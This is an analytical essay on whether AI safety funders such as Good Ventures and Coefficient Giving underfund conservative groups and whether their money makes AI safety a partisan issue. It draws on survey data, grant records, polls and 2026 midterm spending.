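Habryka was roughly right about the money spent in 2024, if Berger's figure includes the whole fund, but wrong about the money raised. He was also wrong to expect Good Ventures' share to stay at 95% or more. In 2025, other donors provided about $200 million of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed, which puts Good Ventures' share at about 80%.

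These percentages are weak evidence about conservative AI groups. A donor who joined a fund against lead poisoning has not agreed to pay for a Washington think tank, and Berger warned that the partners' money was "not fungible", meaning that his staff could not move it between causes. Muehlhauser's denial was specifically about AI governance, which Habryka knew less about. Outsiders can't check the denial because Open Philanthropy generally left other donors' grants out of its public database.

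The amount of money available to conservative groups matters more than any one funder's share of the total. If other donors had $10 million for such groups and good proposals totaled $3 million, Good Ventures' absence would hurt them little, even if it supplied 95% of all other funding. Its absence would be decisive if good proposals totaled $30 million.

### Few conservatives in the pool

Surveys support Muehlhauser's view that there are few people who might write these proposals, at least among effective altruists. In the 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 1,850 people took part. If they all answered the politics question, only about 83 people in the worldwide sample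 were on the right.

A much larger share of Americans place themselves on the right. In YouGov's *Political Viewpoint*, a survey of 3,288 adult citizens in November and December 2024, 34% described themselves as centre-right, right or far right, and 26% as centre-left, left or far left. The comparison is rough, since effective altruists live in many countries and chose to take part in their survey. But even if all the libertarians in that survey were counted as right-of-centre, the right-of-centre share would be 11.8%, about a third of the American figure.

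The gap is wider among effective altruists in the United States. One analysis of the movement's survey data found that 77% leaned left and 2.1% leaned right, a ratio of about 37 to one. Their youth explains little of this, since in the same comparison Democrats outnumbered Republicans by less than two to one (31% to 17%) in the youngest adult generation.

There is also weak evidence that conservatives are more likely to leave the movement. Researchers searched the movement's 2024 survey for people who had answered the 2022 one. They could not find 83% of those on the right and 85% of those on the centre-right, compared with 77% on the left and 73% on the centre-left. The right-of-centre groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance, and people missing from the 2024 survey may have ignored it rather than left the movement.

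There seems to be no comparable survey of people who work in American AI policy. If an institute hired 50 people, all of them American effective altruists, without regard to politics, it would get one conservative on average. Nobody could staff a conservative think tank this way, and a grantmaker whose contacts came mostly from the movement would rarely meet someone able to start one.

A third of American adults are right-of-centre, and many of them work in Congress, federal agencies and conservative think tanks. However, few people have both standing among Republicans and a good understanding of advanced AI. Learning about AI is easier than gaining that standing, and the Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship relies on this.

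### Whether the funder helped to cause the shortage

Habryka blamed the apparent scarcity partly on earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Coefficient's account of its own successes gives his claim some support.

MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students. Its first class had five fellows. By 2026 it ran several classes a year and reported that over 80% of its former scholars worked full-time in the field. Coefficient Giving cites this as an example of early grants compounding. The movement to build more housing is a closer comparison, because it needed political organisers and had almost none when Berger made small grants to it in the 2010s. Those grants were enough to make Open Philanthropy its biggest funder.

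Open Philanthropy's published grants include nothing similar for conservatives who might have gone into AI policy. It started funding the Foundation for American Innovation's AI work only in 2023 and stopped before the fellowship began. If it had paid for such a fellowship in 2017, the first classes would have had seven years to rise through Republican offices before Muehlhauser wrote that good opportunities were scarce.

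The number of proposals can also change quickly. In early 2025 the adviser's technical AI safety team published a detailed list of research it wanted to fund and shortened its approval process. The team gave $157 million that year, over three times its 2024 total of $46 million, according to Coefficient Giving. Better AI models, which made useful experiments easier, also contributed to the increase. Muehlhauser's team had opened its first call for proposals in 2024, covering six subjects, and he told Habryka to send promising conservatives there. His team has not published how many applied.

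Berger now thinks that waiting for applications misses some of the best grants. In his 2026 letter he wrote that staff had often needed to recruit a founder or in effect create an organisation, and that the resulting grants were "far above our bar". Open Philanthropy had done something like this when Cockburn approached Nolan. By this reasoning, a shortage of good conservative applications is a reason for a grantmaker to look for founders.

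A conservative group designed by a Democratic donor's advisers would be open to the same accusation as Humans First, and the evidence for it would be stronger. Nolan was safe from that accusation because his views and reputation long predated the grant. Funding an established conservative to learn about AI would probably be less risky than creating an organisation and looking for a conservative to lead it.

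Habryka also doubted that staff could judge these proposals fairly. He argued that Open Philanthropy needs to stay on good terms with its largest donor, and that people who keep disagreeing with a donor tend to either change their minds or grow distant from the donor. So he expected its cost-effectiveness estimates to be least reliable on subjects where Good Ventures worried about its reputation. Muehlhauser replied that his colleagues often disagreed among themselves about which grants were good enough. Habryka gave no example of a distorted estimate. But if he was right, one can infer little about the quality of conservative proposals from how few met the team's standard.

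### Who judges the proposals

Jason Green-Lowe made a related criticism in 2025. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws until it closed that year for lack of money. Open Philanthropy had declined to fund the center, so he had a personal interest in showing that grantmakers misjudge political work.

His evidence was a count of the staff at five large AI safety grantmakers, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He read their public biographies and looked for several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job that involved persuading people to adopt a policy. One person clearly qualified. He counted five close calls as half an expert each and ten people with about a year's experience as 15% of an expert each, for a total equivalent to five political experts. By similar weighting,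 he found 19 people with research backgrounds, nearly four for every political expert.

He chose the weights himself, but the result does not depend much on them. If each close call counts as a full political expert and not as a researcher, researchers still outnumber political experts by more than two to one (16.5 to 7.5). The biographies may leave out relevant jobs, and some of the posts he counted at Longview were still vacant. Grantmakers also consult outsiders, though he thought many of them had only recently arrived in Washington.

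Green-Lowe's figures measure political experience. They do not show how many experts were Republicans, because someone who had spent ten years working for Democratic senators would also have qualified. The figures still matter to the scarcity claim because a reviewer who has never worked in politics may not recognise a strong conservative proposal. For example, a plan to win over the staff of six Republican committee members may contain no new research. Its value may depend on whether those six people trust the applicant, which a former committee aide could find out quickly by phone.

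In 2016, Open Philanthropy warned that its own methods could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people". It hired a governance specialist in April 2025. Watney and Atran joined later, which made Green-Lowe's count out of date for US AI policy.

His own group advocated on AI policy and has a documented rejection by a funder, but its history is hard to explain as a dispute between left and right. The centre deliberately built relationships with both parties, and its staff held more than 400 meetings in congressional offices over two years. A former employee acknowledged that it had hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members early. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee also reported that most of them would support lobbying but set a very high bar for it, fearing that clumsy advocates would lock in bad laws or make AI a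 partisan issue.

A high bar of this kind could explain some of the missing conservative grants. The employee estimated that between 1% and 15% of AI safety money paid for direct advocacy, and someone familiar with the field's funding gave 2.5% as a best guess. If conservatives who want to work on AI mostly propose advocacy and progressives mostly propose research, a funder wary of advocacy will support few conservatives, whatever it thinks of their politics. Good Ventures' stated reluctance was also about right-of-centre *advocacy*, so that reluctance and a general wariness of advocacy may have affected the same groups.

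### What other funders found on the right

The Future of Life Institute, which does not depend on Good Ventures for money, has sought religious and socially conservative partners. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000, up to a total of $1.5 million, with a deadline in February 2026. The institute chose 16 projects. If it kept to the $1.5 million limit, they received an average of no more than $94,000 each.

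One of the winners was The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website. WORLD's *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit* reported the grant in September 2026. The giver was probably the Future of Life Institute, whose list of winners includes The Gospel Coalition but does not give the amount. The money supports a podcast called "Silicon Spiritualities", a retreat, a women's conference and training for church leaders. In *Give to TGC's AI Initiative*, The Gospel Coalition also asks readers to help pay for the podcast and a book called *The AI Apocalypse*.

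The other projects include a course for pastors at Wheaton College, an evangelical institution, and an event in Washington by the Catholic media group New Polity. Not all are conservative. A Reform Jewish project will examine AI's effects on social justice, and several others are in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Evangelical groups are not necessarily Republican either, so under a strict definition of "right-of-centre", few of these grants went to right-of-centre groups.

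The Future of Life Institute has also made larger grants outside that programme. It gave the Institute for Family Studies $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" (Future of Life Institute, *Institute for Family Studies*, 2026) and the Faith Matters Foundation $174,000 for a Latter-day Saint initiative on AI (Future of Life Institute, *Faith Matters Foundation*, 2026). Both are among the eight recipients highlighted in Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on protecting families from harmful AI companions.

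These grants count against a simple version of the scarcity claim, because enough religious groups applied to fill a programme when the Future of Life Institute advertised to them. But the institute wanted to build a broad movement, so it had more to choose from than Muehlhauser, who was looking for work likely to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. A course teaching pastors about the spiritual dangers of chatbots would probably not have met his standard. The institute also barred winners from spending the money on lobbying, which is much of what a conservative policy group in Washington would want to do.

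Since 2024, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has used separate "freedom" and "fairness" panels alongside its main one to try to reach people its usual reviewers might overlook. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* says that the left or the right often champions a value that would benefit everyone, and that bipartisan consensus can leave such values under-represented. The fund says the panels are not meant to support right-wing or left-wing politics in general.

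Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) offers useful evidence on whether money or suitable applicants were in short supply. The fund had expected its freedom panel to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the panel recommended $13.99 million. Yet applicants who said they were working only for freedom received $1.11 million from all panels combined, about 3% of the $34.33 million round. Those who said they were working only for fairness received $3.6 million. The freedom panel's largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is not a conservative group.

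The panel was chosen for its commitment to freedom and had far more money to recommend than anyone had planned, but it still sent most of it to familiar AI safety organisations. That fits Muehlhauser's account better than Habryka's. It isn't conclusive, because "freedom" is a poor proxy for "right-of-centre", and the fund did not publish how many freedom-only applicants it rejected. Groups that claimed both values received another $10.71 million.

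The Foundation for American Innovation appears to be the only clearly conservative think tank on the 2025 list. More than half of its $777,000 came from the main panel's recommendations, so it did not need special reviewers to get funding. In 2026 Tallinn also supported the Institute for Family Studies, which the Future of Life Institute had already funded. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so this overlap is only weak evidence that suitable conservative groups are few. But funders may be able to increase their number by paying established groups to work on AI. The Institute for Family Studies already had an audience and a reputation for its work on marriage and children, and a grant let it take up AI without anyone having to found a new organisation.

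AI safety as a whole was short of money at the time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants its reviewers wanted to see beyond what Tallinn had funded. Good proposals in the field were therefore going unfunded, even if few of them came from conservatives.

### When the new money arrives

Money may soon stop being the limit for anyone. Smith reported that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners give away a tenth of that each year, or $37 billion, one per cent of their giving would be $370 million, nearly as much as Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. One per cent of that $370 million would be $3.7 million a year, almost four times the total of the Foundation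 for American Innovation's two Open Philanthropy grants.

AI safety grantmaking is already less concentrated. Based on funders' plans and outside estimates, Coefficient's share of AI safety giving by the main grantmakers is projected to fall from about 72% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026, even though its own giving is expected to more than double. Longview expects to direct several times as much as before, and the OpenAI Foundation has started making grants. A conservative group that Good Ventures turns down in 2027 should therefore have more funders to apply to than it would have had in 2024.

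Those places may not welcome the money. Much of the new wealth belongs to employees of AI companies, and Muehlhauser had already found that some policy groups did not want money from anyone with ties to such companies. Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration makes its employees especially awkward donors for a group that needs to persuade Republicans. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much of the money would come to Coefficient, because the donors were separate individuals. Nobody yet knows how many of them will want to fund conservatives.

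So experienced grantmakers may be scarcer than money or proposals. Coefficient Giving reports that a new organisation initially takes far more staff time per dollar than an existing one, and that the two compete for the same few people. It planned to hire about 70 staff in 2026. If its budget grows faster than its staff, it will be easiest to give more to groups it already knows, few of which are conservative.

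Habryka will be able to test his side of the argument with Lightcone Commons, a fund he announced in 2026 with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. It expected to give away about $20 million in AI safety grants that year, and its first call for applications closed in August. Conservatives who avoided Open Philanthropy because of its reputation have less reason to avoid Habryka, its best-known critic. If few of them apply to him either, Muehlhauser's explanation will look considerably stronger.

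## Does the source of funding make AI safety a partisan issue?

Besides objecting to who received grants, Habryka thought the incentives around Good Ventures' money were dividing the parties over AI. He is right only if the parties are dividing over AI and the funding is one of the causes. Polls and votes can show whether the parties are dividing, but they are weak evidence of the cause, because a split that follows one-sided funding may have another cause.

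### How far apart voters are

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys of about 1,300 US adults. Both asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans answered "too little". In June and July, the figures were 80% and 58%. Most respondents (1,241) took both surveys. The gap between the parties shrank from 24 points to 22, which could easily be chance, so the surveys don't show the parties moving apart in those months.

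Pollsters find smaller partisan gaps when they ask people to weigh safety against speed. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that in a September 2025 Gallup poll, large majorities in both parties wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, had a similar result when it asked whether people put safety or innovation first. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports majority support in both parties for a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, which Humans First asked Trump for. In a Vanderbilt University poll, covered in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), Republicans were slightly more supportive of regulating AI than Democrats.

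Democrats and Republicans disagree more about international AI policy. Fox News found in May 2026 that they largely agreed on protecting the public interest, but six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. Groups that want a treaty limiting dangerous AI therefore have more difficulty winning Republican support than groups that want domestic testing.

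Opinion on the speed of AI development may have split by party during 2026. In a poll at the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that similar shares of both parties thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults found a gap of about 25 points between them (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Differences in how the two pollsters recruit people could explain part of the change. But between the polls, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump rejected the idea, so some Republicans may have been following him.

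| What respondents said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They favour regulating AI | Vanderbilt, in Axios, March 2026 | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Protecting the public interest comes first | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Safety comes before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
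| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, in Public Citizen, September 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Review the most advanced models before release | AI Policy Institute, in Star-Telegram, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Coordinate AI rules with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
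| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| They disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 86% | 18% | 68 |

The largest partisan gap is over Trump, but 42% of Republicans were unsure what they thought of his AI policy. The spring survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that the gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, though it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy.

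Neither party has majority support on AI policy yet. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found in a July survey of 3,554 adults that 51% agreed with neither party on the issue. That may be changing, since Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage among likely voters in September.

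### Votes in Congress

Members of Congress have rarely voted on AI safety itself. The best-known roll call came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. The main dispute was between Republicans. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Ted Cruz of Texas had pushed for the ban, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee blocked it because it would have overridden her state's AI laws.

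Senators agreed less than the vote count suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban on state AI laws once it was sure to lose. Blackburn objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed a federal law, but that doesn't show what she would accept in one. Senators could also vote against the ban without worrying about catastrophic risk, since it would also have stopped states from protecting children and musicians.

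Since then the parties have divided more over federal law. Democrats have mostly resisted federal safeguards they consider weaker than the states' own, and before the midterms many preferred to wait until they had more power. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report from June 2026, reports that both parties agree AI needs rules but have done little to write them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal AI law would almost certainly need support from both parties.

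### Money for both parties in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 campaign, AI safety funders sought support in both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, twice its first gift of $20 million. The nonprofit's network included one super PAC supporting Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and another supporting Republicans, Defending Our Values. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, also had a group for each party, with Think Big supporting Democrats and American Mission supporting Republicans. Leading the Future's largest donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them.

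*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups favouring fewer rules had spent $27.9 million, and groups favouring more rules had spent $44.4 million. The $44.4 million includes spending by two groups outside Public First's network, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which mostly attacked Republicans. Gage does not divide Public First's spending by party, so it is unclear whether the Republicans it supported received as much help as the Democrats.

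All four Democrats whom Gage lists as backed by Public First won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Four of the five Republicans lost, and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. One could read this as proof that Republican voters reject candidates who favour AI safety, or that AI-safety funding does not help Republicans.

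However, Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and Republicans on the other side of the AI fight lost as well. Leading the Future backed the Republican in all three competitive general-election races it entered, and all three lost. An allied group spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates, who also lost. Leading the Future's only win outside safe seats was in a Florida district where it supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. A candidate's party was a much better predictor of the result than the AI group that paid for the advertisements.

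The results of these nine races are weak evidence of whether the money had an effect. Suppose it had none, and the Democratic wave gave each of Public First's four Democrats an 80% chance of winning and each of its five Republicans a 20% chance. All four Democrats would then win about 41% of the time, and at most one Republican would win about 74% of the time, so neither result is surprising. The true odds varied between districts, and Wiener's seat was never in doubt for his party, but using more accurate odds would not change the conclusion.

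The other safety-minded groups had even better records. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Ohio's Jon Husted was on both lists, so the groups had ten targets in total. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the national swing against the party.

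A primary is a fairer test, because a national swing between the parties can't decide it. The most expensive was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Public First's network supported Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores lost to the favourite, Micah Lasher. Safety money therefore failed in one of the most Democratic districts in the country, which is a reason for caution in blaming the Republican losses on Republican hostility. Comparing this race with several Republican primaries of similar cost would give better evidence about the parties than the November results do.

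The midterms could still make the issue more partisan. Of the nine candidates on Gage's list, four Democrats and one Republican will be in the new Congress. If those five become the best-known advocates of AI safety rules, a network that set out to help both parties will have produced mainly Democratic advocates. Republicans who lost with its support may also advise others against taking up the issue.

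### Public attention

An alternative to Habryka's explanation is that any issue becomes partisan once enough voters care about it. While an issue is obscure, specialists from both parties can make deals with few political consequences, which some political writers call "Secret Congress". When the issue starts to decide elections, candidates look for ways to differ from their opponents, and primary voters punish anyone who compromises. Some people in the AI safety community expect this to happen to AI by 2028 whatever funders do, so they think advocates should quietly get what they can passed before then.

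Voters are paying more attention to AI. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the partisan gap had not yet widened when Annenberg asked about data centres, through which many people first encounter the issue. Between the spring and summer surveys, opposition to building them nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, which narrowed the gap from 18 points to 15. Voters in ten states then voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

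These figures count against the idea that attention alone is enough, but they don't refute the theory, because party leaders usually take sides before their voters do and few national politicians have built a campaign around data centres. Some politicians are already trying to claim the issue. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together, and Gage says one aim of such groups is to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI money. Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' unions and AI workers. If groups like these succeed, AI could become a Democratic cause without help from Good Ventures.

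### The White House and the industry

Which party controls the White House explains some of the polling better than philanthropy does. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By then, Good Ventures had funded AI policy work for about a decade. If one-sided funding had been making ordinary Republicans less worried about AI, their figure should have been noticeably lower than the Democrats'.

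The difference between the parties' trust in the United States to regulate AI has shifted with the presidency. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* describes a reversal, with Democrats doubting the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did by February 2026. The field's largest donor stayed the same through the change of president. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar change in views of AI companies. The parties saw these companies alike in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, a shift the newspaper linked to the new administration's enthusiasm for AI.

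Trump rejects a slowdown because of the race with China, which also matters more to his voters. The September 2026 Politico poll found widespread fear of AI destroying humanity, but respondents split over whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. An argument about China would probably divide the parties even if effective altruists had not funded any think tanks.

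Industry money itself is harder to blame, because Leading the Future gave to both parties, as business lobbies that want influence under any government usually do. The industry's alliance with one administration probably divides the parties more than its donations do. Sacks gave Republicans a partisan reason to distrust AI safety groups when he attacked "doomers" while advising the president, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon gave them another. Safety groups' links to Democrats made those attacks easier, so the White House explanation and Habryka's can both be partly right.

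### Conservatives with their own reasons

Not all Republicans who worry about AI got their concerns from safety groups. At the National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the nationalist right, speakers have attacked AI for threatening jobs, family life and Christian belief, for weakening children's minds at school, and for giving power to Silicon Valley executives who feel no loyalty to the country. Some warned that it could destroy humanity. These speeches are closer to Steve Bannon's views than to effective altruist research agendas.

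If there are many such conservatives, AI will divide Republicans from each other more than it divides them from Democrats. The data-centre votes and the fight between Cruz and Blackburn fit that pattern. Good Ventures' choices would then have less effect on whether conservatives care about AI than on whether they have the staff and expertise to turn that concern into workable policy.

People on LessWrong disagree about how useful these allies would be. Sceptics point out that many nationalists distrust international bodies and are unlikely to support a treaty with China. The Fox News figures support this concern. Sceptics also suspect that some speakers mainly resent chatbots for siding with the left. Others answer that allies need to agree only on the issue at hand, and would welcome anyone who wants to stop the most dangerous AI development, whatever their motives. The 2025 Senate vote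 is evidence for the second view, because senators with very different motives produced one result. It is weaker evidence that such a coalition could pass a law, since people who oppose the same measure can still disagree about what to enact.

### Leicht's case against a single bet

Anton Leicht thinks the safety movement has made that mistake, as he writes in *The Flood*. The groups that defeated the ban on state laws belong to an alliance of labour unions, child-safety campaigners and right-wing populists, among others. The alliance is good at stopping bills, but most of its members would refuse any deal that gave up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on the most powerful models. Safety groups that depend on the alliance therefore can't easily take such a deal.

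Leicht's main example is a discussion draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules for frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on the loss of state laws and did not mention the draft's safety provisions. Leicht doubts that the bill would have passed anyway. He worries more about how Trahan's experience might affect other politicians who care about AI safety but disagree with the alliance on copyright or labour.

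Leicht also thinks having only a few large safety groups invites attack. Opponents can single out one cluster of funders and raise money against it, as they did in New York. A candidate on the right may also refuse to meet donors with roots in the Democratic establishment. He wants many organisations with different politics, each able to explain AI safety to its own side. Some might combine strict national-security rules for the most powerful models with a free market for everything else, and others might campaign for a pause.

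The argument for concentrating money on one camp is that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and will need labour and child-safety groups to do it, so money spread across other camps would be wasted. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks more money achieves less in a hard-fought election than the argument's supporters assume. In his view, a group first has to persuade some politicians to care, which takes a suitable message and moderate sums. Electing them is far more expensive, and even $19 million from the two sides did not displace the favourite in New York.

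Leicht admits he liked the Trahan draft, and his evidence is one bill and one primary. If the alliance is right that public concern will bring a better deal later, rejecting this one was good tactics. He also gives no example of a right-leaning safety group winning votes that the alliance could not. But his argument does not require anyone to have acted from partisan motives. A movement can end up with a narrow range of allies because a few organisations made reasonable choices and donors had nowhere else to send their money. That makes his diagnosis easier to accept than Habryka's, and his remedy would fit either diagnosis.

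### Personal gifts to Democrats

Even if the grants were politically balanced, they would still come from a couple who have given heavily to Democrats, and the Bull Moose Project counts those donations alongside the grants. An institute that receives a grant has no control over the couple's donations, but a Republican aide who looks up its funder may learn about them before reading any of its research.

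Moskovitz and Tuna's gifts to Democrats have not cut off all access to Republicans. They were already among the largest Democratic donors in 2016, yet a conservative group they had funded supported the First Step Act, which Trump signed two years later. Nine Republican congressional offices have taken Horizon's fellows. But in neither case was a rich industry eager to publicise the connection. AI safety groups now face opponents with money and allies in the White House, so the same gifts may do more harm than before.

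On the Effective Altruism Forum, the debate has mostly been about whether people worried about AI should make political donations at all. Supporters argue that because AI companies spend heavily on lobbying and elections, individual donors should fill the gap left by legal limits on charities. One adviser to donors has estimated that donations to politicians and super PACs do about five times as much good as donations to the best advocacy groups, a figure that others have repeated without checking. The main objection is that political donations are public and can hurt the recipient. The usual example is Carrick Flynn, who lost a Democratic primary in Oregon in 2022 after money from Sam Bankman-Fried made his backers a campaign issue.

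In a related exchange about the movement's broader ties to Democrats, one participant thought that AI governance groups had alienated Trump's supporters by allying themselves with Democrats, and that this had left AI safety in a much worse position. Another replied that bipartisan bills existed and that the issue would eventually become partisan whatever effective altruists had done. Neither could point to a Republican office that had changed its position because of a donor's gifts.

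Stopping now would bring Moskovitz little benefit. His past gifts would remain on record, and critics who also count Reid Hoffman's and Reed Hastings's money could still cite their donations. He also believes in his political work. A donor in his position could do more good by helping conservative groups find other funders. An institute facing the aide's question could then name a funder the aide trusts.

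### A comparison that would isolate the effect of funding

Nobody has yet measured how much the source of the money matters. The simplest test would be a survey experiment. Researchers could show 3,000 Republicans the same proposal for testing AI models and randomly divide them into three groups. One group would read that a major Democratic donor had funded the proposal, another would read that a conservative foundation had, and the third would read nothing about funding. With 1,000 people in each group, support would be unlikely to differ between two groups by more than about four and a half percentage points by chance alone. Repeating the experiment with Democrats would show whether they react the same way to conservative money. Congressional aides would be better subjects than voters, though few would take part.

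A survey of voters could measure the damage done by a donor's name, but it can't test Habryka's claim that the funding changes what groups dare to do and whom they talk to. To test that, funders could choose forty conservative state think tanks, one per state, and give twenty of them, picked at random, $200,000 a year each for AI policy. After two years, researchers could compare how many Republican legislators in each set of states had sponsored AI safety bills. The grants would cost $4 million a year, about 1% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. With only forty states, the experiment could detect only a large effect, but Habryka was claiming a large one.

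Comparing Republicans' views before and after Good Ventures withdrew from some right-of-centre work in 2024 would not reliably show the effect of its funding, because Trump returned to office within months, other donors replaced some of the money, and the only conservative AI group known to have lost its grant later grew.
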